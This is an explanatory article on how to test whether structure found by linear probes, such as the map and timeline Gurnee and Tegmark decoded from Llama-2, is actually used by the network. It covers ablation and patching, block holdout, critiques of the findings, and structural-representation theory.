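# How to tell whether structure found by probes belongs to the neural network

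## Activations, probes and the question they leave open

Probing is a way of finding out what information a neural network carries while it works. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it produces internally, and fits a much simpler function to predict some property of the inputs from those numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recovered a rough world map and a timeline from the internals of Meta's Llama-2 language models. Recovering the map does not settle whether the network computes with it. The map may instead come from the fitted function, the researcher's labels, or regularities in written text that far simpler methods also pick up.

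### From text to activations

A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the steps. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects only that token. A stack of layers then updates the list at every token position. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the list for "sat" can reflect that a cat did the sitting. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), itself a small network, then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the list at the final position.

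*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probing study of how models encode cause and effect, writes one layer's update like this, with $h^{(\ell)}$ for the list of numbers after layer $\ell$:

$$u^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = u^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u^{(\ell)})$$

Both steps add to the existing vector, so $h^{(\ell)}$, called the residual stream, is the sum of the embedding and every layer's contribution so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, and whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. The stream is also a bottleneck because, as *CausalGym* (2024) points out, information from the input can affect the output only if it is present in the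 residual stream of some token at every layer. This makes the stream a natural place to look for that information.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position during one run. Activations change with every input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. For a name, researchers usually read the activation at the last token, the first position at which the model has seen the whole name. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that 97% of the names in one large test set span several tokens under the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models. The choice of position matters for these names because the last token's embedding carries little information about the person or place, and attention has to gather the rest from the earlier tokens.

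Some current models complicate the picture of a single running vector. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel vectors, stacked in a matrix $X_\ell$ that changes by

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\,\mathcal{F}_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

Here $A_\ell$ blends the parallel vectors into one input for the layer $\mathcal{F}_\ell$, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_\ell$ mixes them with each other. Anyone who probes such a model has to say which vector they are probing.

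### Points, distances and directions

A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. In the Llama-2 models, $d$ ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. Ordinary geometry still applies in so many dimensions. Two activations lie some distance apart, and one may lie further than the other in the direction of a vector $v$. The projection $h^\top v/\lVert v\rVert$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies in that direction.

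Single coordinates of the residual stream mean little. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Rotation changes the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. However, if we set aside the normalisation steps inside real models, a stretch with matching changes to the matrices would also leave behaviour unchanged, and a stretch does change distances. Two activations that are close under the ordinary measure may therefore not be close in any way that matters to later layers. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reports one attempt to fix this, a "causal inner product" that redefines angles so that directions correspond better to interventions.

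The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that directions carry meaning. Its strong form says that every feature a model represents corresponds to a direction or a flat subspace, while its weak form says that some features do. The survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues finds much better support for the weak form, so we can't infer from a probe's success on one property that another property is also represented linearly.

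### The linear probe

Belinkov (2021) describes the method formally in *Probing Classifiers*. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, producing an intermediate vector $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$. A probe $g$ maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a prediction of some property $z$. The researcher trains $g$ on examples with known values of $z$, without changing $f$.

If $g$ is a linear function, it is a linear probe. For a number such as a year, the usual recipe is ridge regression. Stack the activations of $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $A$, put the true values in $Y$, and find the weights

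$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples, and the second term reduces this but does not prevent it.

So the researcher scores the probe on held-out data, that is, on examples that played no part in the fit. The standard score is

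$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for example $i$ and $\bar y$ the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For a sense of scale, take events whose years have a standard deviation of 300. An $R^2$ of 0.84 then leaves a typical error of about 120 years, because the error shrinks with the square root of $1 - R^2$.

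Scores below zero are not rare when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, report a probe that fell to −12.3 on sentences unlike its training set, which means its squared error was about thirteen times that of guessing the average. Other probes in the study scored below zero even though their predictions still correlated positively with the truth. These probes partly preserved the order but lost the values, so anyone making a claim about a timeline should state whether it concerns the order or the values.

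A property is decodable if some probe predicts it from activations. The word is silent on whether the model does anything with the information.

### Ablation, steering and patching

To find out whether a model uses structure that a probe has found, researchers change an activation partway through a run, let the remaining layers compute from the altered value, and check whether the output changes.

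Ablation removes a component. To delete everything an activation $h$ has along a direction $v$, subtract its projection:

$$h' = h - \frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

A common variant puts the component at its average over many inputs, since zero has no special meaning inside the model.

Steering adds a vector. With a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and if $v$ really encodes lateness in time, a positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat an event as more recent.

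Patching replaces an activation with the one that the same model produced on another input:

$$h'_{\text{destination}} = h_{\text{source}}$$

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of copying an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If doing this at some layer moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the activation contains information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the model uses that information to answer.

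The direction of a patch changes what it can show. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, as when Heimersheim and Nanda consider two components that can each produce the behaviour alone. Restoring one of them brings the behaviour back, but disrupting only one changes nothing, because the other still produces it. A researcher who had only tried disrupting each component separately would wrongly conclude that neither was involved.

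### Four explanations for one good score

Suppose a probe accurately predicts the year of an event from a model's activations, even for events left out of the probe's training data. At least four things could explain this.

- The model computes with a date. Some later step takes the date from the activation and uses it, for instance to answer which of two events came first.
- The model carries a date it never uses. The information is there, and nothing in the later layers depends on it.
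- The probe assembled the date. The activation holds other features, perhaps one for each century, and the fit weighted them into a timeline because the labels rewarded it for doing so.
- The text had already ordered the words by date. Names from one era occur alongside the same vocabulary, so any record of which words appear together will put contemporaries near each other.

More than one of these can be true. A model could inherit a rough ordering from word statistics and then compute with it, making both the first and the last true.

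The $R^2$ cannot distinguish between them, because it does not depend on what the model does after the layer under study. The ridge formula contains only the activations $A$ and the labels $Y$. Scrambling every weight after that layer would turn the model's output to nonsense, but the activations at the layer would stay the same, and so would the probe and its score.

A probe can also score highly by assembling the structure itself. For example, a model might represent dates only by century, with one feature per century, each in its own direction. A linear probe could multiply each feature by the midpoint of its century and add the results, placing every event in the middle of its century. If the events are spread evenly over ten centuries, each century is a tenth of the range. Variance scales with the square of the range, so the error variance is one hundredth of the total and $R^2$ is 0.99.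 Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same worry about maps, with countries in place of centuries. A more flexible probe could construct more of the structure. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe on a model of the board game Othello that recovers only the list of moves from the activations, then works out the board using rules it learned in its own training.

Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it, without a language model. These probes predicted historical figures' year of death with an $R^2$ between 0.42 and 0.57. Probes on language models do considerably better, but a fair part of a good score can come from word co-occurrence in text, without any computation by the network's layers.

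### Properties the task does not need

A probe can find information that a network does not need for its task. Early work with probes often assumed that networks relied on whatever probes found, and Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this assumption in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some encoders, they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with that version of the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

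Most of this came from the pretrained word embeddings that the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for the same pair fell to about 63%, still above chance and still almost equal between the two. In another test, encoders had to compare the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter into half the strings at random. Probes detected that letter well above chance, but less well in encoders with smaller internal vectors, so spare capacity may partly explain why the encoders kept it.

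These encoders were small, and none was a transformer. The design is also hard to reproduce in a language model, where almost any property of a text might help to predict some later word. Newer studies therefore intervene on the model. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets and decoded nesting depth with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Ablating the depth direction did not reduce accuracy, but blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced it by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. Further interventions on the inputs to attention nevertheless suggested that the model uses depth directions to help determine where to attend.

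In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for whether a statement is true in a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split activations into thousands of learned features and ablated different sets of them. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's True/False answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. On statements not used to select the features, the gap was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%. A probe's direction can evidently mix features the model relies on with others it hardly uses, and the probe's weights do not show which features the model relies on.

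### The order of the tests

The first step is to specify the claim. "The model has a timeline" could mean that activations preserve the order of events, the gaps between them, or the years themselves. Each is a different structure-preserving mapping (a homomorphism) and can fail in a different way. The second step is to decide what a mapping needs besides accuracy to count as a representation, since the century probe above was accurate even though the model had no timeline.

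The next checks do not change the model. Giving the probe random labels shows how much it can memorise, and withholding whole periods from its training shows whether it has merely learned where to place each century. Running it on static word embeddings shows how much of the ordering comes from the text.

Only interventions can show whether the model uses a date in its computation or just encodes it in its activations. The first interventions change the activations along the direction the probe found, and later ones follow the full shape that the activations trace out, which may be curved. After that, one can test whether the network as a whole behaves like a particular algorithm. When several structures fit the same activations, as happens with numbers, one can also test which of them predicts the effects of new interventions.

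The interventions come late partly because they take more work, but mainly because their results are hard to interpret without the earlier checks. For example, steering along a direction built from century features could well change a model's answers about which event came first. This would look like proof that the model represents a timeline, even though it would have only ten separate century categories.

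## The map and timeline read out of Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* appeared in October 2023, during a debate over whether language models learn a mass of surface statistics or a coherent model of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2. Earlier studies had decoded board positions from models trained on game moves, where each square has only a few possible states. Latitudes and dates, by contrast, vary continuously, and Llama-2's information about the places and people came only from text. The paper also includes early versions of several of the checks listed above, along with Gurnee and Tegmark's doubts about them.

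### Six datasets and one kind of probe

The study used six lists of names with known coordinates or dates. The last three columns below give $R^2$ on held-out names for probes at 60% of the model's depth.

| Dataset | Names | Property predicted | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
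| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The world list covers cities, natural features and buildings whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, so that their names would probably have appeared in the text a model was trained on. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all the songs, films and books by one creator together, in either the probe's training data or its test data. Otherwise a probe could have learned an artist's dates from one song in the training data and used them to date another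 in the test data.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, saved the residual stream at the name's last token in every layer, and fitted a ridge regression to each layer. About a quarter of the world names included a state or province, which they moved to the front, so "Dallas County, Iowa" became "Iowa's Dallas County". This keeps the probed token from being part of the state's name, although attention can still carry information from "Iowa" to it.

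Probe accuracy rises steadily through the first half of the layers and then levels off, and larger models do better on all six datasets. New York City is the hardest dataset, probably because few texts discuss the city's individual schools and bridges. A revised version of the paper added the smaller Pythia models, which did much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

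An $R^2$ near 0.9 still leaves large errors when the places span the whole planet. Barenholtz repeated the 7B probes, got almost identical scores, and reported the errors in years and kilometres. The median error for year of death was 95 years, over a range of nearly 2,800 years. The median error for location, on a subset of about nine in ten places, was roughly 760 km, about the distance from London to Geneva.

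Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 hidden units barely improved the predictions, and made them worse for New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. The finding may not hold for every model, since Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, got consistently better results from nonlinear probes on two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa.

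Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little or no difference to the probe's score, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it considerably. The model apparently retrieves a location whether or not the prompt includes a request for one. This makes sense because any continuation might follow, but it also means the information is present in many runs where it isn't needed.

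### A map made from country labels

The main rival explanation is the spatial version of the century probe described earlier, with on-off features of the form "is in country X", all at right angles to each other. Take three countries with equal numbers of training places. In France the places average 47°N, 2°E, in Egypt 27°N, 30°E, and in Japan 36°N, 138°E. With $f_F$, $f_E$ and $f_J$ for the three feature directions, each of length one, a probe can use the weights

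$$w_{\text{lat}} = 47f_F + 27f_E + 36f_J, \qquad w_{\text{lon}} = 2f_F + 30f_E + 138f_J$$

The activation for Marseille contains $f_F$ and neither of the others, so the probe puts the city at 47°N, 2°E, nearly 500 km from its true location at about 43°N, 5°E. It puts Lille, at the other end of the country, at the same point. The information that France is north of Egypt comes from the labels, not from the model. The probe would fit the labels just as well if we swapped the locations of France and Japan in them.

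If latitudes within each country scatter around the country's average with a standard deviation of 2.5°, the variance within countries is 6.25 and the variance between them is 66.9. This map would then score $R^2 = 66.9/(66.9 + 6.25) \approx 0.91$, the same as the largest Llama-2 model on world places.

The real dataset behaves similarly. Barenholtz placed every item at the average position of its true country and got an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama-2 probes. He then replaced each of the 7B model's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country. This discarded all the predicted differences within countries, but $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. When he removed from the activations everything that a country label could linearly predict, a new probe scored 0.01 or less. A score of 0.91 is therefore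 no evidence against the possibility that Llama-2 has only country features, though these results don't show that it has only those.

Models' answers are similarly coarse. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether language models can name the place at given coordinates. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the right country 96.8% of the time and the right city 23.0% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 59.4% and 1.0%. These tests measure output, though, and a model with an imprecise but real map would make the same kind of mistake.

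### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

If the labels supplied the geography, a probe should fail on a country that was absent from its training data. Suppose we add Italy to the example, but only at test time. The activation for Rome contains a feature for which the probe has learned no weight, so the probe outputs only its constant term. For three equally represented countries, that term is the average training position, 36.7°N, 56.7°E, which is in north-eastern Iran. The probe would place Rome there, along with cities from any other country missing from the training data, such as Lima.

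This is the idea behind block holdout. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, fitted the probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They scored the results by proximity error, which for a given city is the fraction of predictions that land closer to the city's true location than the city's own prediction does. A perfect probe scores 0 and random placement scores 0.5. For the 70B model the averages were:

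| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For an unseen country, about one in six predictions landed closer to the target than the prediction for the target itself. That is more than twice the usual error but far better than random placement.

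Random placement is easy to beat, however. A probe that put everything unfamiliar in the middle would score about 0.3 if places were spread evenly over a disc, and 0.375 if events were spread evenly along a line. The probes do clearly better than this on every dataset except New York City. The results therefore don't fit the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which each country or century has its own unrelated features. The timeline probe does especially well, scoring almost as well when a century is left out of its training data.

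On the maps of the missing countries, the probe tended to put a country in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark measured relative position by an angle, so a country could count as correctly placed even if the probe moved it only half as far as it should. They call this pattern of errors weak evidence that the model has learned the features explicitly. They suggest that the model has a spatial layout in its own coordinates, and that the probe memorises how to convert these into degrees. A conversion fitted without Italy could not correct for any stretching or bending of the layout around Italy.

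The same pattern can arise without any coordinates at all. Suppose the model has a feature for "Europe" as well as one for each country, and that France and Germany both lie 60° west of the average training position. The probe has to reach 60 by adding a weight $a$ for Europe to a weight $b$ for the country. Ridge regression prefers small weights, and two countries share the one Europe weight, so with a light penalty it minimises

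$$a^2 + 2b^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b = 60$$

The solution is $a = 40$ and $b = 20$. If Italy is missing from the training data, its places still have the Europe feature, but the probe has no useful weight for the country. It therefore puts them 40° west of the average, which is the right direction but 20° too short. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that their test does not exclude a hierarchy of on-off features whose boundaries differ from those of countries or decades.

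Leaving out a larger block removes more of such a hierarchy. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the 7B model's probe fell to an $R^2$ of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. Its median longitude error for places in Oceania was 148°. With historical figures, he left out five long periods in turn. The median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, but 509 years for people who died by 1150 and 337 for those who died from 1815 onwards. The probe can interpolate across a missing period in the middle of the data, but at the ends it has to extrapolate, which it did badly.

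Failure on a continent does not prove that the model lacks a map, since the conversion from the model's coordinates to degrees could also fail far from the training data. Barenholtz also did not test the 70B model. But success on single countries is weaker evidence of a map than it first appears, because most countries have neighbours that stay in the training set.

### Lakes, cities and principal components

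Another possibility is that the model represents latitude separately for each kind of place, with one direction for cities and another for lakes, and that the probe adds these directions together. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one type of entity at a time. The 70B model's error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures, but it rose from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books. The predictions were still ordered well, so the probe seems to have shifted a whole category in time.

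This is decent evidence against separate directions for each type. It has no bearing on the country explanation, because a lake in France would have the same "France" feature as a French city, so the probe would place both equally well.

As a further check, Gurnee and Tegmark limited how much the probe could memorise by fitting it to only the leading few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components, the rank correlation between predictions and truth rose much faster than $R^2$ did. They take this to mean that a few dominant directions contain the order of places and events, and that the remaining weights convert that order into degrees and years.

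In Barenholtz's replication, a probe on the 7B model scored 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude with 300 components, against 0.88 for both with all 4,096 dimensions. Memorisation by an oversized probe therefore cannot explain most of the score. But the difference between Europe and Asia presumably affects many words, so features for continents and countries could also be among the directions of greatest variation.

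### Space neurons and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that the model uses these features by examining single neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer reads the residual stream through one set of weights, computes one number, and writes back along a fixed direction. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's.

Several of these neurons are fair probes themselves. When Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto a neuron's weights, the result followed the true location or date for every type of entity in the dataset. One neuron in the 7B model, number 3610 in layer 19 (L19.3610), had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. These neurons' weights came entirely from learning to predict text, so the coordinate and date labels cannot have created the correlations, although they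 did guide the search for the neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark call this very strong evidence that the model has and uses the features.

They also intervened on a few neurons in the 7B model, using prompts about a famous song, a film and a book. Each prompt had the form "… by … was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They fixed neuron L19.3610 at a series of values on every token and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely continuations. They ran nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing L19.3610 alone was enough to change the predicted decade in all three cases. This is causal evidence about the property that the neuron tracks, but it covers only one neuron and three prompts, and the results are shown as curves without a measure of how far the predicted date moves for a given change in the neuron.

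In the ablation experiments, they set one neuron at a time to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten contexts in which the model's next-token prediction worsened most. For the space neuron L20.7423, the correct next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. In the worst case, after a phrase about Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes, the loss rose by 1.97, so the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its former value. For another space neuron, L20.7573, all ten contexts concerned climate, and in seven the correct continuation was a code for a type of tropical climate, such as "Aw" or "Am".

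These lists fit the rival explanation at least as well as they fit a map. A neuron that responds to places in Europe will correlate with longitude, and one that responds to the tropics will correlate with latitude, even if neither encodes a coordinate. The time neurons are harder to interpret. When Gurnee and Tegmark ablated L19.3610, only two of the ten contexts most affected were incomplete years, and most of the others were song and album titles. The lists contain only the largest effects, without averages or comparison neurons, so they don't show whether the damage was specific to space and time.

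The evidence that the model uses this structure is uneven. The model seems to use a time-related neuron when it completes a decade, and ablating certain neurons makes it worse at predicting words related to geography. No experiment tested whether it uses positions to work out anything else, such as which of two cities is further east or how far apart they are. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, "but do not show", that these features support a fuller causal model of the world.

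### The charge of mere correlation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *muddles about models*. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, because something can correlate with space without representing it. He also argued that the finding was less new than it looked, since researchers had inferred rough geography from text with much simpler methods as early as 2009. Dallas and Austin, for example, both appear in sentences about Texas, a pattern that can be found without a large language model. Barenholtz later tested this objection by probing static word embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

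Marcus also published comments by his collaborator Ernest Davis, who noted that the paper's map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis reasoned that if the model really uses this map, it should get the distances from those cities wrong in a matching way, and he was willing to bet heavily that it would not. This is a good test because such a specific pattern of mistakes would be hard to explain unless the model used those positions. A failure to find the pattern would be less conclusive, since the probe may have misplaced the cities by converting the model's coordinates badly.

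Davis's other point was that the recovered longitude runs from −180 to 180 without the ends meeting. Fiji and Samoa are about 10° apart across the date line, but their labels differ by about 350. This reflects the probe more than Llama-2, because ridge regression on raw degrees treats the two as being at opposite ends of the world, whatever the activations look like. Chen and colleagues instead fitted probes that minimised distance over the surface of a sphere, and got maps that looked more like the real one. They also changed the activations of their two smaller models to see whether predictions about countries would change accordingly, which the original study had not attempted.

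In the abstract that Marcus quoted, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that the models had "literal world models". In the revised version, they wrote of "preliminary evidence" and "basic ingredients of a world model", and added that representations of space and time are not by themselves a dynamic causal model. This weaker wording fits the experiments better.

### A mesh in place of coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that Llama-2 represents places with a "discretized hierarchical mesh" rather than by storing a latitude and a longitude. The mesh would be a set of reference points at several scales, and the model would represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points. For Lyon, it might combine a point for western Europe, one or two for France, and some finer ones for the Rhône valley. Larger models would have more reference points and finer scales, perhaps down to neighbourhoods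 within a city.

Unlike a plain list of categories, the mesh allows degrees of closeness. Strasbourg is in France but only a few kilometres from Germany. With country features alone, its activations would be no closer to those of the German town across the river than Marseille's would be. In a mesh, Strasbourg and that town would share most of their nearby reference points, so their activations would be close together.

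One of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama-2 contains geographic structure finer than countries. After he removed all the information that country labels could linearly predict, a new probe on the 7B model still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. This would fit a mesh, but also a set of on-off features for provinces and regions.

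To tell these apart, Gurnee and Tegmark proposed looking for the model's own reference points instead of fitting probes to human coordinates. They also suggested following a model through training to see whether separate "is in place X" features become organised into a geometry at a particular point or gradually. If the mesh exists, it could preserve which places are near each other at each scale without preserving distances in kilometres, and a probe scored in degrees would be a poor way to detect it.

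## Stating the claim as a structure-preserving mapping

"The model represents space" could describe either a mesh of reference points or a stored latitude and longitude, though the two would preserve different relations between places. No experiment could refute the claim, because it doesn't specify which relations the activations must preserve.

Swoyer's *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991) gave the definition that much of the later literature starts from. In a structural representation, the pattern of relations among its parts mirrors the pattern of relations among the parts of the thing represented. This is useful because we can reason about the representation to learn about the thing, as when we measure a road on a map to find out how far we have to walk.

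To apply the definition to a network, an analyst has to name four things:

- the vehicles, meaning the internal states that do the representing, such as the layer-20 activations at the last token of song titles
- the target, such as the songs' release dates
- the mapping between them, such as the projection of each activation onto a direction $w$ that a probe found
- the relations that the mapping preserves, such as "earlier than"

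The result might read: "In at least 90% of pairs of songs released 15 or more years apart, the older song's activation has the smaller projection onto $w$." Anyone can check this on songs that were not used to find $w$, and it may turn out to be false.

The relations are the easiest part to leave out. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, points out that we can pair off the whole numbers and the fractions one to one, so the two sets are the same size. But their orders differ, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3. We can't say whether the two sets have the same structure until we specify which relations matter.

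### Homomorphism and isomorphism

Write the target as a set $A$ with a relation $R$, and the vehicles as a set $B$ with a relation $S$. A function $f$ from $A$ to $B$ is a homomorphism if, for all $a_1$ and $a_2$ in $A$,

$$R(a_1, a_2) \;\Rightarrow\; S(f(a_1), f(a_2))$$

The mapping $f$ is an isomorphism if the converse also holds and $f$ maps each item to its own vehicle, with no vehicles left over.

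Many philosophers have defined representation by isomorphism. Maley argues in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026) that this is too strict. His example is a thermometer whose column moves in steps of 1 cm between 0 and 100 cm. It has 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures, so the two can't be paired one to one, yet the thermometer works. A homomorphism allows a range of temperatures to share one height.

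In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory had relied on partial isomorphism, which can leave some items out of the mapping but pairs the rest one to one. He now concedes that homomorphism is the better choice. His own reason is that a one-to-one mapping would rule out redundancy, where two vehicles have the same content.

Language models need both allowances. A song's name produces a different activation in every sentence that mentions it, though its release date stays the same, and the model may not distinguish 1965 from 1966. Redundancy is not a problem for a probe, because it can map many activations to the same date. Coarseness affects the choice of relation, because a mapping that gives two years the same position can preserve "no later than" but not "strictly earlier than".

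### Resolution

Maley builds coarseness into his definition of analog representation, the kind found in liquid thermometers and hourglasses. Something is an analog representation of a quantity $Q$, with resolution $r$, when

- it has a property $P$ whose amount specifies the amount of $Q$
- $P$ is a monotonic function of $Q$, so it never falls as $Q$ rises, and this function is a homomorphism from $Q$ to $P$
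- a rise or fall in $P$ reflects a rise or fall in $Q$, but a change in $Q$ shows up in $P$ only if it is larger than $r$

The last condition is slightly too strong. If a thermometer steps at each whole degree, its reading changes when the temperature goes from 13.9 to 14.1. A safer condition is that changes larger than $r$ always show up.

We have to estimate a network's resolution, and it can be very coarse. Barenholtz's probe for year of death had a median error of 95 years. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, two deaths would have to be about 330 years apart for the probe to order them correctly 95% of the time.

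A coarse timeline is still different from a set of categories. Maley illustrates this with two sensors that could stop a supermarket conveyor belt when the shopping reaches the end. One measures the distance to the nearest item and trips below a threshold. The other trips when an item breaks a beam of light. Both give a yes or no, but only the first is a limiting case of analog representation, because an engineer could refine it into ten levels of distance, while the broken beam has no underlying quantity to refine.

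The same test separates two networks that both sort events by century. The first places the centuries in order along a single direction, so it has a timeline with a resolution of about 100 years. The second has ten on-off features, one for each century, of equal length and at right angles to each other, so every century is the same distance from every other. Those features don't put the fourteenth century between the thirteenth and the fifteenth, and adding on-off features for decades would not change that.

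### Grades of structure

Suppose a network places the years 1900, 1920, 1960 and 2000 at positions 1, 2, 5 and 9 along some direction. Whether it "preserves time" depends on the relation:

| Relation | What the mapping has to do | Positions 1, 2, 5, 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Betweenness | put a year that lies between two others between their positions | holds |
| Order | give the earlier of two years the lower position | holds |
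| Ratios of distances | give a gap twice as long twice the distance | fails: gaps of 20 and 40 years become 1 and 3 |
| Adding 40 years | move by the same amount from any starting year | fails: 3 steps from 1920, 4 from 1960 |

Betweenness is weaker than order because reversing a timeline changes the order of events but not which events lie between others. Betweenness matters more for maps. Isaac notes that a picture in linear perspective preserves betweenness but not distances, and that the London Underground map preserves little more than which stations connect. Longitude has no order once we go all the way around the globe.

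These grades support different inferences. If the positions preserve only order, a network could use them to work out which of two films is older, but not whether a third film is closer in time to the first or the second, unless the order already determines the answer.

### What the usual scores measure

Rank correlation compares only the rankings of the two lists, so bending or stretching the scale doesn't change it as long as the order stays the same. In the example, it is 1, the maximum.

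$R^2$ measures how well the predicted values match the true ones after the fit has set the scale and starting point, so a perfect score would mean equal intervals. A high score does not guarantee them. The best straight line through the four points scores 0.987, yet it turns the two 40-year gaps into 37 and 49 years. The errors are more informative here than the score, because the line's predictions are too late at both ends and too early in the middle, which is typical of a bent scale.

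Similarity analysis doesn't use a probe. The researcher measures the distances between every pair of activations and between every pair of dates, then correlates the two sets of distances. The idea goes back to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who called such a match a second-order isomorphism. He found that the time people take to judge whether two pictures show the same object grows linearly with the angle between the views. As Isaac points out, this result doesn't depend on a theory of what the parts of a mental image are.

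For the four years, the distances have an ordinary correlation of 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.96. The rank correlation tests whether longer gaps between years correspond to longer distances, and the ordinary correlation also tests whether they are in proportion. Neither distinguishes earlier from later, because reversing a timeline leaves every distance unchanged. The analysis also normally uses the whole activation, so the distances reflect everything else the model encodes about a song as well as its date. It also uses ordinary distance, which may not be the measure relevant to what later layers compute.

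So the usual scores are all close to perfect for a network that gets the intervals wrong. They can also miss failures of order. The century probe described earlier had an $R^2$ of 0.99 with no order inside any century, and its rank correlation would be about 0.995. With ten equal centuries, only about one pair of events in ten falls inside the same century, so those pairs hardly affect the score. A claim of finer order needs a score computed within centuries, like the one Barenholtz computed within countries.

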